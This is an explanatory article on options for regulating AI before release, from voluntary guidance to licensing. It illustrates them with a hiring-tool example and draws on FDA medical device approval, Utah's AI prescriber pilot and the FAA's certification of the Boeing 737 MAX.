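# Licensing and vetting AI systems before release, compared with voluntary guidance

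## The options, from guidance to licence

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through rules, checks and penalties that apply to AI systems and to the firms that make or use them. Some apply before release (ex ante), when a firm must test, report or ask permission. Others apply after release (ex post), through inspections, fines and lawsuits. The options range from voluntary guidance, which is published advice on good practice with no penalty for ignoring it, to the gatekeeping model, in which a firm may not release a product until someone with authority has approved it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) places national policies on a similar continuum, with the United States near the hands-off end, China at the opposite end and the European Union in between.

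One example, a program that scores job applications and rejects the weakest before a recruiter has looked at any, shows how the options differ. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers already use AI in this way. Such a program could mark down qualified people because of their sex, race, age or disability, and repeat the error at every employer that has bought it.

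### One hiring tool under seven sets of rules

Under **voluntary guidance**, the vendor that makes a recruitment tool doesn't have to file anything. The British government's guidance on these tools, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), is mainly for the employers who buy them. It suggests questions to ask the vendor, such as what data the model was trained on and how accurate it is for different groups. In one of its worked examples, an employer asks for a bias audit of a program that scores CVs and learns that the program may disadvantage disabled applicants. The employer buys it anyway, but sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer, and the vendor promises a new audit every six months. The guidance doesn't require either of them to do this, though general law still applies to them, including the duty under the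 Equality Act 2010 to make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. Parallel Parliament's *Recruitment* (2025) records that in November 2025 the minister answered a parliamentary question about plans for guidance on AI-driven recruitment by pointing to the 2024 guidance.

**Disclosure** laws require someone to publish facts about the tool. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, puts this duty on the employer. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use a screening tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it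 selects from the most-selected group. If the tool passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. The law doesn't require the employer to act on a low ratio, though anti-discrimination law may. The city doesn't approve auditors and requires only that they have no part in the tool and no financial stake in the employer or vendor.

The fine for a first violation of New York City's AI hiring law is at most $500, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, under amendments that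 also prohibit its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

**Registration.** The vendor enters the tool in an official register, giving its name, version, purpose and a contact. An official checks that the form is complete but does not judge whether the tool is fair. The authority gets a list of who sells what and knows whom to contact when complaints arrive.

**Self-declaration.** The law sets requirements for the tool itself. The vendor tests it, assembles a technical file and signs a formal statement that the product meets those requirements. Lawyers call this procedure a conformity assessment, a term that also covers procedures run by an outside body. The EU's AI Act lists hiring tools among its high-risk uses and relies mainly on the vendor's own assessment of them. An authority that later receives complaints can demand the file and punish a false or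 empty declaration without first proving that any particular applicant was denied a job.

**Certification by an outside body.** The requirements may be the same, but the vendor may not sell the tool until a laboratory or auditing firm certifies that it meets them. Usually the government has accredited the certifier and the vendor pays it. New York's audit is loosely similar, since an outsider examines the tool before use, but it has no pass mark, and an employer may keep using a tool with a poor result.

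Under **official approval of the product**, the vendor sends its evidence to a public authority and waits for a decision. Officials can ask for further tests, limit the approval to certain kinds of job, or refuse. In type approval, a form common for manufactured goods, officials approve a design and the maker may then sell every unit built to it. Copies of a program are identical, so the difficulty for software is updates. A vendor that retrains its tool every month needs to know whether last month's approval covers the new version.

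A **licence for the firm** is official permission without which its activity is unlawful. The authority examines the company's staff, testing procedures, security and record of complaints. A licensed vendor can then release new tools without seeking permission for each one, as long as it keeps to the licence's conditions.

How demanding these options are depends more on who has the burden of proof, and on what happens if officials don't respond, than on the amount of paperwork. The side with the burden of proof must produce the evidence and loses if that evidence falls short. The table gives the usual form of each option.

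| Option | Who must act | Burden of proof | If the authority says nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody | An applicant or regulator must prove a breach of general law | The vendor sells | None for ignoring the guidance |
| Disclosure | Employer or vendor publishes | Authority must prove that the disclosure is missing or false | Sale and use continue | Usually a fine |
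| Registration | Vendor files an entry | Authority must prove that the entry is missing or false | The vendor sells once it has filed | Fine, or a ban on the unregistered tool |
| Self-declaration | Vendor tests and signs | Vendor must hold proof on file; authority must find the fault | The vendor sells once it has signed | Fine, recall or withdrawal from sale |
| Outside certification | Vendor applies, certifier decides | Vendor must convince the certifier | The vendor sells once the certifier agrees | Fine for selling without a certificate; loss of the certificate |
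| Product approval | Vendor applies, authority decides | Vendor must convince the authority | The vendor may not sell | Punishment for selling without approval, even if nobody comes to harm |
| Licence for the firm | Firm applies, authority decides | Firm must prove its competence; authority must prove a breach to revoke | A new firm may not start; a licensed firm carries on | Suspension or loss of the licence, which stops all the firm's products |

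Small changes in drafting can move an arrangement from one row to another. If the law treats an application as approved after 90 days without an answer, approval is close to registration with a right of veto. Registration becomes a form of approval if vendors must wait for a number that officials can withhold. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as proposals for the United States and finds the conventional categories malleable in this way.

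Liability after the fact applies alongside every option in the table. An employment lawyer told Giella that American courts are letting claims against vendors go forward, as in a case against the software company Workday, but that employers remain responsible for the outcome.

Any option that sets requirements can state them as high-level principles or specific rules, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats as ends of a spectrum. For the hiring tool, "the program must not discriminate" is a principle. "No group's impact ratio may fall below 0.8" is a rule, borrowed from an American rule of thumb that treats anything under four-fifths as a warning sign. A vendor can check compliance with the rule by simple arithmetic, but the vendor and the authority must first agree on what counts as proof of compliance with the principle.

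### What the rule applies to

The hiring vendor may not have built the model in its product. Many vendors rent a general-purpose model from a larger developer. Such a model can draft letters and write code as well as sort CVs. Rules about hiring apply to the vendor's tool and the employer's use of it, while rules about general-purpose models apply to the developer, which may not know of the vendor. The EU's AI Act initially focused on how AI is used, and negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center observes that this shifted attention from particular applications to the technology itself.

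Proposals of the second kind usually concern frontier models. Schuett and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems. Because this definition is relative, a model can drop out of the class when its competitors improve, even though it can still do as much harm as before.

Licences, too, can cover different things. Guha and colleagues distinguish licensing models from licensing the actors who train or apply them. A product licence permits the sale of one tool or model, which the authority can test before deciding. To license a firm, the authority judges the organisation and trusts it with products that do not yet exist. Some proposals would require permission earlier, before a training run, the long computation that produces a model. There is then no model to test, so the authority can examine only the plan, including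 the amount of computing power, the security of the site and the developer's promises about when it will stop. A hiring vendor that rents its model would not need this permission, though it would be affected if the developer's application failed.

In pre-release vetting, a government or an outside body examines a system before the public can use it. Officials can vet a model without having the power to block its release, and an office can license models without vetting them, as when it issues a permit to anyone who pays the fee.

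The difference began to matter in practice in 2026, when the United States set up a federal review of frontier models before release but said it was not a licence. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before other selected partners receive them. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that the relevant section authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from a statute. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing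 AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That label is accurate if developers do not release models without permission, even though no law requires them to get it.

### Two ways for an approval body to be wrong

Anyone with the power to approve a product can err by approving a dangerous one or by refusing or delaying a safe one.

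Suppose an authority approves hiring tools whose impact ratio for women, measured in a trial, is at least 0.8. One vendor submits a fair tool that passes 30 per cent of both men and women. In a trial with 100 men and 100 women, chance alone will push the women's ratio below 0.8 roughly once in every six or seven trials, and the authority will refuse the tool. Another vendor submits a tool that passes 30 per cent of men and only 21 per cent of women, a true ratio of 0.7. In a trial of the same size, its measured ratio will be 0.8 or better about three times in ten, and the authority will approve a tool it meant to exclude. Raising the pass mark would exclude more biased tools but also refuse more fair ones. A larger trial reduces both errors. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the fair tool almost never fails and the biased one passes about one time in 25. But the larger trial takes longer, and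 it keeps a good tool off the market for the extra months, as a wrongful refusal would.

The public usually blames an official more for wrongful approval than for wrongful refusal. The people harmed by a bad product are identifiable, and a signed, dated approval links their injury to the official's decision. Wrongful refusal is harder to notice. If the authority turns down a hiring tool that would have been fairer than the recruiters it replaced, the applicants those recruiters overlook will never learn that a better tool existed. Mistaken approvals are also easier to detect because only products in use generate data. An official who is unsure can ask for another study, which looks diligent and postpones the decision. The imbalance in blame is weaker when the people waiting for a product know about it and can organise, as patients with a fatal disease sometimes do.

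### Proportionality and risk tiers

Proportionality is the principle that the burden of a rule should match the size and likelihood of the harm it prevents. Few governments, for example, would put a spelling checker and a hiring tool through the same procedure. A frequent but trivial error may justify a lighter rule than a rare catastrophe, and a severe but very unlikely harm may justify a lighter rule than its severity alone would suggest.

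Judging every product separately would be slow, so legislators sort products into risk tiers, and all products in a tier face the same duties. One way to assign tiers is by intended use. The EU's AI Act does this with four tiers, which the Stanford Cyber Policy Center lists as unacceptable risk, high risk, limited or "transparency" risk, and minimal or no risk. A high-risk AI system is one that faces stricter duties because of its intended use, such as hiring or medical care. The same underlying model can therefore be in the lowest tier when it recommends films and in the high-risk tier when it rejects applicants.

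The other way is to set the tier by what a model can do, or by the computing power used to train it. This suits general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Computing power is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Training a standard language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just over the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report on models above it until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

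Computing power is only a proxy for danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. A capability threshold is based on the abilities themselves, but nobody knows whether a model meets it until the model has been built and tested. The American order of 2026 uses a capability threshold for one ability, skill in cyber operations. It does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and it leaves federal agencies to set the threshold. The threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Developers therefore have to ask the government whether a model they are building is covered.

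## Medical devices and drugs: approval scaled to risk

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and the riskier medical devices in the United States. It is the best-known example of the gatekeeping model, and some proposals for frontier AI call for "an FDA for AI". The agency examines riskier products more closely. A bandage needs almost no official attention, while a pacemaker needs clinical trials. Nearly all medical AI falls between the two.

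### From policing labels to demanding proof

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but a company could sell a new drug without government approval. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the syrup as an "elixir". The company had checked its flavour but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the label was false, since "elixir" implied that the syrup contained alcohol and it contained none.

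Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. If officials did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the application took effect automatically.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked and ended automatic approval when the FDA didn't respond in time. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and Kelsey had kept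 it off the American market using the 1938 law. But the disaster gave Congress a reason to pass a stricter rule about effectiveness, which is usually slower and more expensive to prove.

### Device classes and routes to market

Congress extended the FDA's oversight to medical devices in 1976. The agency assigns each type of device to Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk), and can move a type to a lower class as experience accumulates. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites soft contact lenses, which went from Class III to Class II, and ventilator tubing, which went from Class II to Class I.

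Most Class I devices are exempt from review, and their makers only have to register their facilities and list their products. A Class II device usually needs clearance, known as a 510(k) after a section of the 1938 Act. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If a device has no predicate but its risks are low or moderate, the company can ask for a De Novo classification, which creates a new device type that later companies can use as a predicate. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, normally from clinical trials.

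The fees in the table are for the year ending September 2027 and come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page. The decision targets come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

| Route | What the company must show | Standard fee | Small-business fee | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing before sale, beyond registration and listing | No application fee | No application fee | None |
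| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a device on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
| De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under stated controls | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee |

Most makers also pay $13,785 a year to register each establishment, including those whose devices are exempt.

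Companies wait longer than the targets suggest, because the FDA's clock stops while a company answers a request for more information. Of the 510(k) applications from fiscal 2024 that had reached a decision or passed their deadline, the agency decided 99 per cent on time. Yet companies waited an average of 139 days in total, against a joint goal of 124. Premarket approval took an average of 302 days for applications from fiscal 2023. More recent decisions have been slower, according to an analysis by the investment firm BTIG, which found averages of about 156 days for 510(k) clearance and 599 for premarket approval in the first half of 2026 (MedTech Dive, 2026). A few very slow cases raised the premarket approval average, which covers only 23 devices. The agency had cut more than 3,000 jobs the year before and was trying to hire more than 2,000 people.

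These figures exclude the time a company spends gathering evidence before it applies. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 devices that received priority review between 2006 and 2013. The median length of the main clinical trial was three years.

### How one AI device reached the market

IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) lists LumineticsCore as a landmark authorisation. The program, originally called IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Without a doctor having to interpret the photographs, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

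No earlier device made that decision without a clinician, so the company had no predicate and asked for a De Novo classification. It ran a trial with 900 diabetic patients at ten primary care sites and compared the software's answers with an expert reading of more detailed images. The software identified about 87 per cent of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared about 90 per cent of the rest. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the software finds about 87 of them, misses about 13 and refers about 90 of the others to a specialist unnecessarily. The FDA judged this acceptable for a screening tool and granted the request in April 2018, about three months after receiving it.

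The decision put retinal diagnostic software in Class II and set "special controls" for all software of that type, including clinical performance data, tests with the people who would operate the device, and a training programme. In 2020 Eyenuk obtained 510(k) clearance for a rival product, EyeArt, using IDx-DR as the predicate. Eyenuk still needed clinical data because the special controls required them.

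Many other AI devices have reached the market with less evidence. A 510(k) generally does not require a prospective study, which follows new patients instead of running the software on stored records. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates, because each device needs only to resemble an earlier one that may itself have been poorly tested.

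Almost all AI-enabled medical devices take the 510(k) route. The FDA's public list contained 1,614 such devices in September 2026, by IntuitionLabs' count, of which 1,553 (96.2 per cent) had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The agency cautions that the list is incomplete. The list also leaves out much of the AI in hospitals, because the FDA regulates only a subset of health care applications as devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The list has grown quickly. The FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts ten AI devices in its first decade, which began in 1995, and MedTech Dive counts 331 in 2025.

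### Updating a model without a new application

The maker of a cleared device ordinarily needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Makers of Class III devices file supplements to their premarket approvals instead. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counted 41 new premarket approvals and 2,210 approved supplements in 2025.

Congress created an alternative for devices in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA reviews the two together. IntuitionLabs dates the agency's current final guidance on these plans to August 2025. A plan has three parts:

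- a description of the changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data it will use and the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control the risks

Suppose the maker of an eye-screening program wants it to work with two more models of camera. In its plan, the company could commit to collecting a set number of photographs from each camera, retraining the program, and testing the new version on patients whose images were not used in training. The plan might require the program to detect at least 85 per cent of cases with each camera. If the new version detects 88 per cent and meets the other conditions, the company records the results and releases it without another application. The company can't release the new version under the plan if it detects only 83 per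 cent. It also couldn't use the plan to add a test for glaucoma, because that would be a new use and would need its own application.

The FDA thus approves a method for judging versions that don't exist yet, and trusts the company to apply it honestly. This makes product approval more like licensing the firm. The approach works only when the company can list its changes in advance, which is harder for a device built on a general-purpose model that another developer updates. In 2026, the FDA sought comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Benchmarks alone are usually weaker evidence than a clinical trial, and AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the agency is considering a "competency assessment" that would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation.

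### Recalls of AI devices

If light review lets faulty AI devices onto the market, some should later be recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

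*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices from much the same list. Companies had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices, above all whether they combined software with hardware. Devices that did were more than four times as likely to be recalled at any given time. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, but the uncertainty ranges, about 2 to 17 per cent and 1 to 13 per cent, largely overlap.

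The evidence from the two studies is suggestive but not conclusive. They cover largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Lee and colleagues found that publicly listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls, and suggested that these companies face pressure from investors to launch early. But a recall depends on someone noticing the fault, and these companies' products may be in more hospitals, where more people can find faults. A company may also have tested its device even if the FDA's public summary reports no validation.

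Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective studies, or granting temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. A temporary clearance would let a device into use sooner.

### The cost of delay

The modern argument about the drawbacks of requiring approval began with drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated from earlier market trends that the number would have stayed near 40 without the law, and saw little sign that the drugs it kept out were worse than those it let in. By his estimate, patients lost more from missing and delayed drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other critics pointed to a "drug lag", in which British patients received new medicines years before Americans.

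Both parts of Peltzman's argument are open to dispute. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had not passed the same law, although the fall there was smaller. Some of the American decline therefore had other causes, such as a shortage of promising compounds. As for quality, the 1962 amendments led the FDA to re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and it eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. A fall in the number of new drugs is a smaller loss if many of the missing drugs would not have worked.

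Ariel Stern, then at Harvard Business School, used about 30 years of FDA records to compare approval times for the first company to bring out a new type of high-risk device with those for the companies that followed. The first company waited 7.2 months longer, or about 34 per cent. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that the pattern is reversed in drugs, where early entrants have an advantage. Such a delay is hard for a small firm with one product and limited cash to bear.

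Stern also examined nine device types for which the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain. Approvals after the guidance came about 40 per cent faster, a saving of 6.1 months, according to the Smith School of Business. Part of the gain could be due to the agency's growing experience, since it may publish guidance only once it understands a device. Still, much of the pioneers' delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what officials wanted, which an agency can reduce through guidance without lowering its standard of proof.

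The fees are a small part of what companies spend. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms that found average FDA-related costs of $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one needing premarket approval. Today's fees are less than one per cent of those sums. The firms reported their own costs and stood to benefit from lighter rules.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

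Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, tested the effect of lighter rules by comparing device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not moved, before and after each change. In 12 cases the agency had moved a type from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and new device submissions rose by 140 per cent or more, depending on the measure and the comparison group, and firms with little experience of the FDA gained most. The number of new firms rose by 600 per cent, but from a very low base of one per device type every ten years.

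Patenting rose less after devices moved from Class II to Class I, a change that usually ends review before sale, and the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. But prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent, and hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61 to 71 per cent relative to the comparison groups.

Devices became safer after officials stopped checking them, which Rogers attributes to liability. In the 1990s a company could often cite its FDA clearance as a defence in court, but it lost that defence when its device moved to Class I. Larger companies, which could not escape a big judgment through bankruptcy, increased their safety research most. When the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, after the defence had disappeared, safety did not change. Approval before release can therefore weaken liability after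 release. This effect remains strong in Class III, where the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law.

Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, questions the safety results in an earlier version of Rogers's paper. The FDA's database of adverse events began taking reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I came soon afterwards, so comparisons with the years before may partly reflect the changes in reporting. Rogers replies in the later version that these changes would not easily explain why safety stayed flat after 2015. He also finds a similar decline in adverse events per procedure, though only for the 15 device types with suitable data.

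Fiedler also objects that the FDA chose these devices because it already thought them less dangerous than others in their class. The results are therefore weak evidence about a typical Class III device, which limits what anyone can infer from them about new technology. Rogers accepts this, and also finds that a device type's age matters. In the fitted estimates, safety no longer worsens after a move out of Class III once the type has existed for about 30 years, or after a move out of Class II once it has existed for about 63 years. These ages are rough. When Rogers used counts of serious events instead of their share of all reports, the relation with age was only marginally significant for the Class III moves and not significant for the others. Even so, the pattern supports strict review while people are still discovering how a product fails, and lighter rules later.

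### The value of making firms produce evidence

A company may not run an expensive trial if nobody requires it, especially when a bad result would ruin the product. Doctors then have to learn from their own patients which devices work, and a good device may sell slowly because doctors can't tell it from a poor one. Mandatory testing gives all doctors the same information before they choose. Rogers cites a related argument by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues that approval builds demand by giving buyers confidence in new products.

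In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) tried to weigh this benefit against the harm from delay. They compared the markets for coronary stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, in the United States and the European Union, where companies could start selling with less evidence. They found signs that doctors learned something valuable from the stricter American tests. They then built a model of supply and demand to estimate how much testing would produce the greatest total benefit to buyers and sellers. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from that level, and Europe would have gained from more testing. Better monitoring after sale could have increased the total benefit further.

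This result is compatible with Rogers's. Grennan and Town studied a high-risk implant, about which another year of trials could still reveal a good deal. Rogers studied devices that the FDA had decided it understood, often based on evidence that its earlier rules had forced companies to collect.

### Utah's staged permission for an AI prescriber

A regulator can also allow a product to be used under close supervision, then relax the supervision as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The one-year pilot began in October 2026 (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). The state gave permission for it (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to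 the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which oversight loosens in three stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

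If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. This limit is useful to know for a skin cream, but it would give little reassurance about a drug that could kill. A fault that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the first 500 cases. The weekly checks may catch it later, but only after patients have received the prescriptions.

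## Aircraft certification and nuclear reactor licensing

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license a reactor before a utility can build or run it. Official inquiries found that the FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding a dangerous part of it. Critics of the NRC, including President Trump, accuse it of the opposite failure, reviewing reactors so slowly that few companies build them.

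### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design and aviation's form of type approval. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, from a first briefing to approval of the factory.

Early on, the FAA sets the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. If the rules do not cover a feature of the design, the agency can write special conditions for it, grant an exemption, or accept an equally safe alternative. The manufacturer then writes plans for showing compliance with each rule by test, calculation, inspection or simulation. FAA engineers decide whether each method is sound.

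Inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, and pilots fly them. To test compliance with the stall rule, for example, pilots raise the nose until the wings lose lift and observe how the aircraft behaves. The FAA, or someone acting for it, must find that the aircraft complies with each rule. The FAA then issues the type certificate.

The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which it gets by showing that its factory can reliably build copies of the design. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a company with an approved factory can obtain the airworthiness certificate "without further showing". The FAA can tighten control at any of these stages. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft,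 and it returned part of that job only in September 2025.

Engineers also rate each way a system could fail by its severity. A "major" failure, which makes the aircraft harder to control or adds to the pilots' workload, may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which could destroy the aircraft. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so the rating determines how much backup equipment a system needs.

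New versions of an existing aircraft go through a shorter process, in which only the changed parts and the parts they affect need a new assessment. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth variant of that design.

### Delegation to the manufacturer

The FAA does not have enough specialists to make every finding itself. Federal law lets it delegate the work, and at Boeing it delegates to a unit of company employees. They check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries, and an FAA office supervises the unit.

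Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work to manufacturers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. Delegation gives regulators expertise that they would struggle to hire, but it also creates a conflict of interest. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, cites a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

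### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines to save fuel. In some conditions the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. If the pilots countered MCAS with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, it activated again after five seconds.

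Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which allowed it to rely on a single sensor. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome. In the first activation on the second aircraft that crashed, MCAS ran for nine seconds and could have moved the stabiliser about 2.4 degrees.

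The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which fault is coming. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that Boeing simulated the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that could cause it. That fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the real emergency was much more confusing than the simulated one.

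For flight conditions outside the normal range, Boeing gave the failure the higher rating of "hazardous". To meet the limit of one in 10 million, it multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. The system itself could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The international team said this was not a standard way of showing compliance.

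The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several points at which important information did not reach the right people at the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Four delegated employees knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
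- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated employee agreed to this.
- In 2016 a delegated employee raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not pass them to the FAA.
- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

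The committee acknowledged that Boeing had no legal duty to share the 2012 result, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But in January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal that deferred prosecution.

The FAA also failed to follow up on the information it had about MCAS, which was incomplete and scattered among groups that did not talk to each other. The international team believed that if the agency's specialists had known the full details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis and found the danger. Some engineers in the office that supervised Boeing had little experience with the key technology.

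### The crashes and the response

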